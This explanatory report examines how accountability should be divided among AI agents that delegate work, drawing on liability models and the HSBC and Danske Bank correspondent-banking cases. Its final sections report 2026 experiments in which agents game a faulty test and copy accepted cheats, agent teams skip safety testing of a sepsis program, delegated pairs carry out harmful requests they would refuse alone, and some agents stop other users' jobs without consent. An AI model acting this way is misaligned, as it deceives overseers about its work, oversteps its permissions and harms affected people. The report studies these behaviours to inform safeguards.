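A claim against B's company does not settle how to divide the blame among the agents. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for dividing it as part of a method for deciding how much authority to delegate. The paper's first version sets out tests on intensive-care records, share prices and student data, but reports no results.

The formula uses a delegation degree, α, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much decision authority an agent receives. At 0 the agent only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review. In a chain of k sub-agents, the accountability weight of sub-agent j is

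w_j = α_1 × … × α_j × (1 − α_{j+1})

and the weight of the last one is w_k = α_1 × … × α_k. Multiplying the degrees up to α_j gives the authority that reached agent j. The term in brackets is the fraction of it that agent j kept.

Suppose the furniture maker gives A a degree of 0.9, A gives B 0.8, and B gives C 0.5:

| Party | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
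| C | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 0.90 |

The weights add up to α_1, here 0.9, and not always to 1 as Sun's lemma states. The missing 0.1 is the authority that the furniture maker kept. Giving the first delegator a weight of 1 − α_1 would repair the lemma, but neither the definition nor the proof includes this weight. The description of the symbols does not resolve the problem, because it describes α_j as the degree to which agent j delegates onward, while the formula works only if α_j is the degree to which authority was delegated to agent j.

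Sun also derives a ceiling on any single agent's weight, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)^k, where ᾱ is the highest degree in the chain. The ceiling for this chain is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing, and the largest weight is only 0.36. One step of the proof is wrong, since it implies that A's weight cannot exceed 0.09. The ceiling is still valid, but a simpler argument gives a lower one. No sub-agent can receive more authority than the first delegator passed on, so no weight can exceed α_1, which is 0.9 here.

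A more serious problem arises when an agent delegates everything. If B raises the degree it gives C from 0.5 to 1, B's weight falls from 0.36 to zero and C's rises to 0.72. These weights are defensible as a measure of who made the final decision, because C alone would have picked the carrier, and an investigator asking why the price was so high should start with C.

The formula is hard to defend as a measure of accountability because it leaves out B's decisions to choose C and give it the file. It would also let B escape responsibility by supervising less. Tomašev and colleagues would still hold B accountable for the whole task, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal who selects an agent carelessly can be liable for that choice. B should therefore keep some responsibility for choosing and supervising C, however much authority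 B hands over.

### Why a delegator should keep a share

An economic argument also supports this conclusion. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company has to cancel a contract, which forces the other party to cancel one of its own, and so on. Each company chooses which contract to cancel, much as each agent chooses whom to hire.

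Suppose the first company can cancel either of two contracts. Canceling one costs $110 in total. Canceling the other costs $100 directly but sets off nine more cancellations at $100 each. If the company has to pay only for the direct loss, it will cancel the second contract, saving itself $10 and causing $1,000 of damage.

The researchers solve this by fixing each company's percentage of the total loss in advance, with the percentages adding up to 100. Each company then pays least when the total loss is smallest. This works only if every company that has a choice bears some share. The researchers recommend basing the percentages on how many of the possible paths include each company, which gives the first company the largest share. By the same reasoning, B should bear part of the loss from C's work whenever B could have hired someone else.

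The full scheme would be hard to apply to a marketplace of agents. It needs a known network of companies that agree on their shares beforehand, and it charges even companies the cancellations never reached. It also assumes everyone knows what each choice will cost, but B could not have known how C would handle the file.

### Why agents may delegate too often

Low liability can affect how often developers delegate as well as whom their agents hire. In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hoshino models this as a game in which a regulator first sets a liability share, γ, and developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks between agents. Every division creates a handoff, which can lose context, add to the cost of audits and blur responsibility. The over-fragmentation theorem states that if developers bear only part of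 these costs (γ < 1), they will create more handoffs than is best for society.

For example, suppose a handoff saves a developer $10 but causes $12 in extra audit work and mistakes. If the developer pays only half of that $12, it still gains $4 and goes ahead, even though the handoff causes a net loss of $2 overall, whereas it would not go ahead if it had to pay the full amount.

In Hoshino's model, the resulting loss does not depend on how long the workflow is, how productive the agents are or how high handoff costs are in general, so longer workflows or better agents would not remove the problem. Because enforcement costs money, the regulator should raise γ only until the next increase would cost as much to enforce as it saves, which may be short of full liability. The loss that remains at that point grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss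 to about a quarter. Cheap, reliable records of who hired whom could therefore be worth more than their direct savings suggest.

The theorem assumes that handoffs impose costs on other people. A handoff to a careful specialist might reduce those costs, and discouraging it would then do harm. The model also treats the number of handoffs as continuous to find a single equilibrium, but real handoffs come in whole numbers, so a small gap in liability may make no difference. In the example above, a developer who bears 90% of the cost would pay $10.80 to save $10, and so would refuse the handoff just as a fully liable one would. The model's workflow has a fixed order, while an agent such as B may decide to hire C halfway through a job.

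### Grading the choice of a sub-agent

RAILS judges an agent's choice of sub-agent separately from the work. Whenever one agent hires another, the two sign a new agreement that states the task, its limits and the evidence needed for payment. Each agreement leads to its own verdict and its own entry in a lasting reliability record. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan write, "The delegation itself is a graded action." An agent's record reflects the quality of its own work as well as whom it hired, on what terms and how strong the evidence had to be.

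Google DeepMind's own example resembles the furniture maker's. A logistics agent has a limit on the fees it may pay. It hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, which reserves a port slot for more than the limit. The port has done nothing wrong, and nobody can easily undo the reservation. If each hire had its own agreement, an investigator could see whether the broker passed the limit on. If it did, the carrier agent broke its agreement; otherwise the broker is at fault, even though the carrier agent made the booking.

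In the furniture maker's case, C's record would suffer for the price and for sending out the file. B's record would suffer for hiring C and for handing over more data than the job required, and A would also be criticized for handing over too much data. Unlike Sun's formula, this approach does not let B avoid blame by giving C complete control. The protocol can also treat permission to hire others as an added risk and require stronger evidence from an agent that has it.

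de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan do not settle how severe the grade should be. B might have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly, or a reckless one that happened to work. A fair grade would have to consider what B knew when it hired C, such as C's past record and the other offers available, and not only the result. The researchers' tests covered the acceptance of finished work and the rules on evidence, not the choice of a sub-agent.

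Grades also matter only if customers can connect them to the agent they are about to hire. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one operator could create many seemingly unrelated agents to manipulate a reputation system. After a bad grade, B's company could offer the same software under a new name, unless the marketplace ties every record to the company that runs the agent.

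## Who was punished in the HSBC and Danske Bank cases

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, partly because its American subsidiary, acting as a correspondent, had not checked its Mexican one. In 2020 New York fined Deutsche Bank, a correspondent that had moved more than $267 billion for the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank and kept doing so despite knowing a good deal about the branch's problems. In December 2022 Danske, the respondent, pleaded guilty to deceiving the American banks that moved dollars for the branch.

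### HSBC's Mexican affiliate

HSBC Bank USA was the correspondent, and HSBC Mexico, an affiliate with the same parent company, was one of its largest Mexican customers. US law required banks to check foreign banks that held accounts with them, including affiliates. But HSBC Bank USA's manuals exempted affiliates, and from at least 2006 to 2010 it carried out no due diligence on them. These facts come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate when it settled.

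HSBC Bank USA used a computer system to flag suspicious wire transfers. It gave each customer one of four risk ratings, based mainly on the customer's country. The system skipped customers in the two lowest categories unless the bank had classified them as high-risk for some other reason. Mexico stayed in the lowest category until May 2009, although the State Department had named it a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering in March 2000.

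The missing due diligence made the low rating more harmful. A review could have led the bank to classify HSBC Mexico itself as high-risk, and the system would then have monitored its transfers despite Mexico's low rating. Without that review, the system skipped more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion. Across all low-rated countries, it skipped more than $200 trillion in transfers in four years, about two-thirds of everything the bank processed.

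HSBC Bank USA also bought surplus dollar bills from banks abroad. One or two compliance officers reviewed the cash trades of 500 to 600 customers by hand. In April 2006 FinCEN warned that smugglers were taking drug cash into Mexico and that it could return through the banks. That July HSBC Bank USA stopped its monthly monitoring of cash from affiliates. By the end of 2008 it had bought another $9.4 billion in bills from HSBC Mexico.

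At least $881 million in drug money passed through HSBC Bank USA, including proceeds of the Sinaloa cartel in Mexico and the Norte del Valle cartel in Colombia. Traffickers deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars a day at HSBC Mexico, in boxes they designed to fit the teller windows. Brokers gave the cartels pesos for these dollars, then used the dollars to pay American exporters for goods that Colombian businesses had ordered.

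The $881 million equals about 0.13% of the $670 billion in transfers that the bank failed to monitor, and some of the $881 million crossed the border as cash. Nobody has shown that most of the $670 billion was criminal.

### Why common ownership was a poor substitute for checks

HSBC Mexico was a separate bank called Bital until HSBC bought it in 2002. At the time, HSBC's head of compliance found "no recognizable compliance or money laundering function" there. HSBC put its name on the bank in early 2004, but an American employee who trusted that name was relying on controls that did not fully meet the group's standards until at least 2010.

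Ownership also reveals little about a bank's customers, who were the source of the risk. In January 2006 HSBC Mexico audited its dollar accounts in the Cayman Islands, of which it had about 1,500. More than half of the accounts in the audit lacked proper customer information, and 15% had no customer documents at all. HSBC Mexico did nothing about this for two years, and by then it had 35,000 Cayman dollar accounts.

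Having the same parent company should at least have made it easier for HSBC Bank USA to get information about HSBC Mexico. HSBC's headquarters in London knew about the failed audits. In February 2008 Mexican officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that they had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering money, and he reported this to London. HSBC Mexico's executives thought telling headquarters was enough. Headquarters did not explain the problem to HSBC Bank USA, whose top compliance officer learned of it only in 2010, through the American investigation. When she asked why nobody had told her sooner, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

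HSBC Bank USA could have become suspicious without help from London. In 2006 it was buying about $7 billion a year in dollar bills from Mexico, nearly half of it from HSBC Mexico, which had been only the country's fifth-largest bank when HSBC bought it. In November 2007 Mexico's central bank noticed that HSBC Mexico was exporting far more dollars than its market share would suggest. HSBC Bank USA could have made a similar comparison from its purchase records.

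### The $1.9 billion settlement

HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, a total of $1.921 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Two of the four charges concerned the weak monitoring program and the missing checks on affiliates. The other two concerned payments for countries under US sanctions, so the total covered more than the Mexican failures.

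HSBC avoided a guilty plea through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors filed charges but agreed not to pursue them if the bank met certain conditions for five years. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said officials had considered the damage a prosecution might do to others. "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. *Sweetheart settlement for HSBC bank on drug money laundering charges* (Grey, 2012), a critical article on the World Socialist Web Site, cited a New York Times report that the authorities considered HSBC "too big to indict".

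Breuer and the critics largely agree on why the department did not seek a conviction, but disagree about whether it should have. A conviction might have hurt depositors and businesses that had no part in the offense. But if size protects a bank from conviction, the correspondents that handle the most money have the least reason to fear one.

### False answers from Danske Bank's Estonian branch

HSBC Mexico did not need to lie to its correspondent because the correspondent never asked it questions, but Danske's correspondents often did. When Danske bought the Finnish lender Sampo Bank in 2007, it also acquired an Estonian business that served people and companies from outside Estonia, including many from Russia. These non-resident customers produced more than half of the Estonian branch's profits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted with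 its guilty plea, the branch processed about $160 billion in payments for them through US banks between 2007 and 2016.

The statement numbers the three American correspondents instead of naming them. Berthelsen (2020), in *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase*, identifies JPMorgan as the one that left in 2013. Deutsche Bank's dates fit the one that left in 2015. The bank that replaced JPMorgan opened its account in October 2013. The court papers do not name it, though press reports have linked Bank of America to the Estonian branch.

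When JPMorgan staff visited Danske's Estonian branch in September 2008, employees there told them that the branch had no automated system for monitoring transactions. They also said that if JPMorgan questioned a client's payments, the branch would advise the client to divide its business among two or three companies. JPMorgan objected in writing. On a call that November, executives from Danske's headquarters claimed that JPMorgan had misunderstood, and promised that the group's monitoring software would reach Estonia by the end of 2009. The software never arrived, because Danske had cancelled the branch's move to its central computer system as too expensive. JPMorgan accepted the executives' account and kept the branch as a customer for almost five more years.

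One exchange shows how the branch got around JPMorgan's checks:

1. In December 2011 JPMorgan asked about a shell company, meaning a company with no real business, that appeared to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. It also asked for anything relevant about the company's affiliates.
2. The branch named the company's owner but said it had nothing to add. The owner had three other accounts there.
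3. In February 2012 JPMorgan told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The branch replied that the company no longer had an account.
4. The owner continued to bank at the branch through three other shell companies.

JPMorgan had investigated the right company, but the owner remained after the company was removed. A JPMorgan employee later changed the procedure to require a respondent bank to confirm in writing that it had dropped the owner as well.

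By July 2013 Danske expected JPMorgan to close the account and was looking for a "plan b". It told the replacement bank that it wanted to send its payments through fewer providers, and did not mention JPMorgan's concerns. The replacement bank asked Danske to confirm that the Estonian branch met head office standards. One employee warned colleagues that Danske could not confirm this. Danske's head of compliance decided that the branch met the standards, partly on the grounds that the replacement bank's own filters would stop payments the branch had missed, so each bank was relying on the other's checks.

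The branch's head of anti-money-laundering filled in the replacement bank's forms in October 2013. He wrote that the branch had no high-risk clients, although he had helped write a 2012 memo about how many of them it had. He also described an automatic monitoring system that did not exist. In July 2014, after more assurances from Danske, the replacement bank cancelled a visit to Estonia. A similar visit in 2008 had given JPMorgan its most accurate information about the branch.

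### The whistleblower and the guilty plea

In December 2013 a senior employee of the Estonian branch warned Danske that non-resident customers were using shell companies, giving false account documents and possibly laundering money. Danske sent auditors from outside the branch, who confirmed within days that some customers were shell companies with false or incomplete files. One auditor described a "fire raging". The branch's own staff had carried out most of the earlier audits, which had produced very different findings. In April 2014 an outside firm listed 17 shortcomings, but after two executives objected, Danske cancelled a contract with investigators who might have examined its employees' conduct.

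The whistleblower's allegations reached the executives who were profiting from Danske's non-resident business. Danske did not tell the authorities or its US correspondents, which could have cut off the business's access to dollars, until the Danish regulator asked questions at the end of 2017. It chose to close the business gradually, and about $40 billion more passed through the United States from 2014 to 2016.

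The replacement bank still discovered by itself, in May 2015, that some of the companies had hidden Russian owners, and it told Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies. Danske did not act for three months. Then another correspondent withdrew, and Danske sent that bank's payments to the replacement bank too, including more than $200 million for non-resident customers.

In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* that it would credit about $850 million of this for payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Danish authorities. A judge approved the agreement in January 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Danske Bank Forfeits $2 Billion After Pleading Guilty to Fraud* (2023).

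Danske's crime was lying to its correspondents to get and keep its accounts. Prosecutors could prove this from questionnaires and emails, without tracing the origin of each customer's money. The plea gave other respondents a reason to be careful about what they tell a correspondent. *Key Takeaways From Danske Bank’s Settlement of DOJ and SEC Fraud Charges* (2022), the law firm Skadden's advice to clients, urged foreign banks to review whether their past statements to US correspondents were accurate and complete, and whether any errors could make them liable. But the penalty came nine years after the false forms, too late to protect the bank that had relied on them.

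### What each correspondent could have known

The three correspondents received different warnings and stopped at different times:

| Correspondent | Main warnings | Amount moved | End of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | September 2008: no automated monitoring, and staff who helped clients avoid its checks | $34 billion for non-resident customers, 2011–2013 | Agreed on August 1, 2013 to a closure within 90 days |
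| Deutsche Bank | June 2008: rising alerts about non-resident customers; September 2010: highest possible risk score | More than $267 billion for all the branch's customers, 2007–2015 | October 7, 2015 |
| Replacement bank | May 2015: Russian owners behind shell companies | $3.8 billion for non-resident customers, 2013–2016 | January 2016, when Danske closed the non-resident business |

The replacement bank had the least information, because it received Danske's false answers without the five years of experience that JPMorgan had. JPMorgan could have left in 2008. When it did leave, it let Danske close the account voluntarily because it wanted to keep its relationship with the rest of the Danske group. That protected JPMorgan, but it also let Danske invent an innocent reason for needing a new bank.

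Deutsche Bank had the longest record of concern about Danske's Estonian branch. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020) says Deutsche Bank rated its clients' money-laundering risk from one to ten. The branch started at eight in 2007 and rose to nine in November 2009 and ten in September 2010. Deutsche Bank trained the branch's staff in 2009 and threatened to close the account in April 2011. In November 2013 a compliance director drafted a memo that found a "basis for closure", but apparently never sent it, and two weeks later argued for keeping the account and reducing the risk. Deutsche Bank kept the account for two more years. It valued its business with the wider Danske group and believed it could control the risk.

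Danske had misled Deutsche Bank too, promising in 2008 that the branch was moving away from non-resident customers. That might excuse Deutsche Bank's patience for a year or so. But by 2010 Deutsche Bank had concluded from its own evidence that the branch was not improving enough, so it can't blame the deception for what it did next.

### Why New York fined Deutsche Bank

The New York order also covered FBME, a bank headquartered in Cyprus and licensed in Tanzania. Deutsche Bank rated FBME's Cyprus operation as high-risk throughout their relationship and handled 478,379 transactions in dollars for FBME, worth more than $618 billion. In March 2007 Deutsche Bank asked about an offshore company that banked with FBME. FBME answered that it had identified the owner but that Cypriot confidentiality law prevented it from giving the name. Three years later Deutsche Bank flagged another transaction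 by the same company but kept FBME as a client. The US government eventually determined that the owner was a Russian businessman with ties to a Syrian facility that developed non-conventional weapons.

FBME's answer shows a weakness in leaving customer checks to the respondent. Deutsche Bank could not tell whether FBME had checked the owner thoroughly or not at all. A correspondent in this position can still refuse the company's payments, even if the respondent has a lawful reason for its silence. Deutsche Bank decided to stop serving FBME only in July 2014, within three days of FinCEN naming FBME a primary money laundering concern. By then, Deutsche Bank was the largest of the few Western banks that still served FBME.

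Deutsche Bank identified 826 suspicious transactions that referred to FBME from 2008 onward, about one in 580 of all those it handled for FBME. It identified 340 that referred to the Estonian branch's accounts from 2007 to 2015, about one in 4,800 of all those it handled for the branch. These rates depend on how hard a bank looks, and they do not by themselves prove that it should have closed an account. New York's stronger criticism was that Deutsche Bank lacked specific enough criteria for when repeated high scores or large numbers of suspicious transactions should end a relationship, so its staff could raise the score to ten without having to take any further action.

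Deutsche Bank agreed to pay New York $150 million, which also settled the state's findings about its service to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The state's financial regulator, Linda Lacewell, said the bank had failed to monitor customers that it "itself deemed to be high risk", according to Axios' *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein* (2020). New York faulted the bank for its response to what it already knew about Danske's Estonian branch, not for failing to vet each of the branch's customers.

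German prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation into Deutsche Bank's work for Danske but closed it for lack of evidence, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). The prosecutors fined the bank €13.5 million in a separate matter, for filing suspicious activity reports late.

### Whether the penalties made checks better

HSBC did more checking. In March 2008, four employees at HSBC Bank USA were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, or more than 3,000 each. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people did this work. The bank spent $244 million on anti-money-laundering work in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009. It also closed 109 correspondent relationships because of their risk, and other banks were closing such relationships too in the years of heavy fines.

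Some of HSBC's changes addressed the causes of the failure more directly. HSBC Bank USA began treating affiliates like any other customer, and managers had to tell affiliates in other countries about serious weaknesses. The new monitoring system covered every transfer and recorded who originally sent the money, so the bank could look at its customers' customers. These changes would have brought HSBC Mexico's payments under review. However, the list of changes comes from HSBC's settlement documents and covers staff, spending and procedures, but not how much more criminal money the bank caught.

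Deutsche Bank's record gives reason to doubt that more checks are enough. It held annual discussions with the Estonian branch, visited it, trained its staff and raised its risk score, but year after year its notes on parts of the branch's controls read "no changes to previous discussion". The bank already had grounds to close the account, and another review would only have added to them. A rule requiring it to decide whether to keep the account, for example after a year at a risk score of ten, would probably have done more.

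HSBC's penalty also had little visible effect on the people running the Danske accounts. The Estonian branch gave its false answers to the replacement bank ten months after HSBC settled, and Deutsche Bank decided to keep the branch as a client the following month. Bloomberg Law's *AML Groundhog Day Again* (2020) counts 15 years of findings against Deutsche Bank for the same weakness in correspondent banking. A Federal Reserve order in July 2023 again covered the Danske account, but the payments in question ended in 2015, so the order does not show that Deutsche Bank's checks stayed poor after New York's fine.

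Critics thought the penalties were too small. In *The HSBC Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2012), the Financial Transparency Coalition asked whether $1.9 billion fitted the scale of HSBC's conduct. In *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank* (2020), MLex called Deutsche Bank's New York fine relatively small for a repeat offender and attributed this to the bank's cooperation. Comparing a fine with the sums transferred can mislead, because a correspondent earns only a small fee on each payment. Deterrence depends on how much the bank earned from the account and how likely it was to get caught. Danske's executives had reason to think they would not be caught, since nine years passed between the false forms and the plea.

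### The people behind the payments

The banks' shareholders paid most of the settlement money. Grey objected that the authorities had charged no HSBC executive. HSBC did replace most of its senior management and take back bonuses from senior staff at its American operations, including the chief executive, the chief compliance officer and the head of anti-money-laundering work. But some of these consequences fell on compliance staff in the American operations, which headquarters had kept uninformed about Mexico. Business executives had also frozen the compliance department's staffing in 2007 to cut costs.

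Danske's plea settled only the company's liability. The statement of facts describes in detail which executives edited an answer or ignored a warning, but refers to them only by job title. It also records that Danske did not hold employees accountable while it was slowly closing the non-resident business.

Fining a bank can stop criminals from moving money through it without punishing them. In HSBC's case, however, the American investigation into HSBC Mexico's accounts also led to the arrest, extradition and conviction of what prosecutors called "numerous individuals" who had used them. The Justice Department gave no total, so we cannot tell what share of the $881 million these people had moved. Danske itself concluded that billions of dollars had links to money laundering and other crimes, but its guilty plea did not punish the customers who had sent the money.

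### The same failures with agents A, B and C

An HSBC-style failure could occur if one company owned both A and B. Suppose the furniture maker buys a freight company, and B with it. Under its rules, A skips checks on any agent from the same group. B then hires C without checking it, and C overpays for freight and sends out the order file as before. The freight company's engineers had already told head office that B never vets the agents it hires, but nobody told the team that runs A. To prevent this, A would have to treat B like an outside agent, and head office would have to pass on known faults. The shared owner could even make A's checks stricter by giving A direct access to B's records.

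In a Danske-style failure, B's company lies on a signed form, stating that B gives each sub-agent only the data it needs and logs every message the sub-agent sends. B does neither. A notices that C has leaked a file and tells B never to use C again. C's company renames the agent, and B hires it again the next day, so A's ban would have to cover C's company as well as C. A would also need evidence from outside B's company, such as the carriers' own records of what they received. If the furniture maker then drops B without telling anyone why, the next customer will see the same signed form and no warning.

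A failure like Deutsche Bank's could happen without any new deception. Suppose A records three leaks by agents that B hired and gives B the worst possible risk score, but continues to use B because it finds cheap freight and its company also buys a lot of furniture. The score has no effect unless someone has decided in advance what it triggers. The furniture maker could program A to stop sending B any customer data after a second unexplained leak, and require a named manager to give written reasons before restoring access.

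## What experiments and a hiring marketplace show about agents that delegate

People in a group often do less to prevent a harm than they would alone, because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. HSBC Mexico's executives showed this when they told London about the drug money and considered their part done. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether AI agents behave similarly. Most of their experiments used agents under a single operator, with no contracts between them. RentAHuman, a hiring website where strangers offered each other money for work, provided evidence from outside the laboratory.

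### One agent against a team of nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. (Siddarth Srinivasan, the lead author, is not Anita Srinivasan, who wrote the law-journal post.) In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the job among eight coding agents, giving each one part. The coding agents shared files but could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

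In one task the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 artificial patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, 28 of them sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the first goal, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the budget.

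The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less on the other two models.

In a second task the agents built a news recommender and had to balance readership against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The furniture maker therefore could not learn how B behaves in a team by testing B alone, or by looking at B's good record in a team on a different kind of job.

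The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with ordinary requests and some with unethical ones. An AI judge then scored how ethical the proposals were. Teams built on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse than a single agent, but the gap was smaller with most of the newer models.

### How responsibility fell between the agents

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on realistic data, seen that the program was missing patients and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether an agent that saw the problem left it to another agent, argued that it did not need fixing, or carried on without comment. The model had to support each label with a quotation. The model also had the run's final score, which may have influenced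 what it looked for.

Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points, so these three behaviors accounted for 84% of it. But the researchers had not assigned the behaviors at random. An agent that gives more weight to patient safety might both test more and write a more cautious program, and the analysis would then attribute some of the effect of that caution to testing.

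On the news recommender task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap. Agents in ordinary teams saw harmful results in 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well but leaves most of the recommender result unexplained.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect when one agent hands a task to another. For most of the six models tested, a pair of agents was more likely than a single agent to carry out a harmful request. Pairs complied at rates of up to 65% on tasks that the same model largely refused when asked directly. The delegating agent acted as if handing over the task ended its liability, and the subordinate followed instructions it would have refused when working alone. Giving stricter instructions to only one of the two agents was not enough to prevent this.

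### Why a named lead did more than a discussion

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to bring the teams up to the level of a single agent. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points of the safety score, for those they analyzed most closely:

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
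| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The average for the group chat on the sepsis task combines very different results. The chat raised the score by 54 points on Mythos Preview, made no difference on Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 3 points on Opus 4.6.

Reviews and safety instructions did not reliably close the gap either. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole.

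Srinivasan and colleagues observe that agents tend to keep to their assigned part, which is usually what a user wants. That may be why review did so little, since a reviewer looks at one part at a time and can leave the finished system to others. The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was told to make sure the whole system was safe, so it had a reason to run the finished program. It could also repair the program, because it was allowed to change any file.

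The manager wrote the safety specification before dividing up the job, and every coder received a copy. Teams with a specification did not test more, so the researchers infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part. Neither the specification nor the lead was reliable alone, and the lead achieved almost nothing on the recommender. Using both was the most reliable option, but on the recommender the average team with both still did worse than a single agent.

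The furniture maker could easily copy the specification. A could write "send customer details only to the carrier that wins the job" and require B to pass this instruction on to every agent it hires. The safety lead would be harder to copy, because its power came from a workspace that all nine agents shared. The furniture maker's agents can't edit B's files or stop C's messages unless the companies behind B and C agree.

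### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see each other's work can also learn bad conduct from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments covered six commercial models, but at least 80% of the agents ran on one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

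Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

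When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

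Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 172 agents then saw one of these cheats, and 59 of them cheated anyway, because the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

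Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Vaid did not control which other agents cheated, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed a single line in a record. Still, it suggests that a cheat can spread without official approval.

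The habit was less persistent than readers might infer from the 94% figure. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

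For a marketplace, the danger is automatic acceptance. If escrow pays C whenever a booking passes a simple check, and other agents can see how C passed it, one shortcut could become normal practice. But competing agents may not be able to see each other's work, which would slow the shortcut's spread. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

### When each user has a separate agent

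The agents in these teams shared a goal, whereas A, B and C work for different companies. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models in each. In every setting, the separate agents did worse overall than a single coordinator serving everyone, even when they could message each other.

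In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger groups also had more idle agents. On Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents on Opus 5 never did this.

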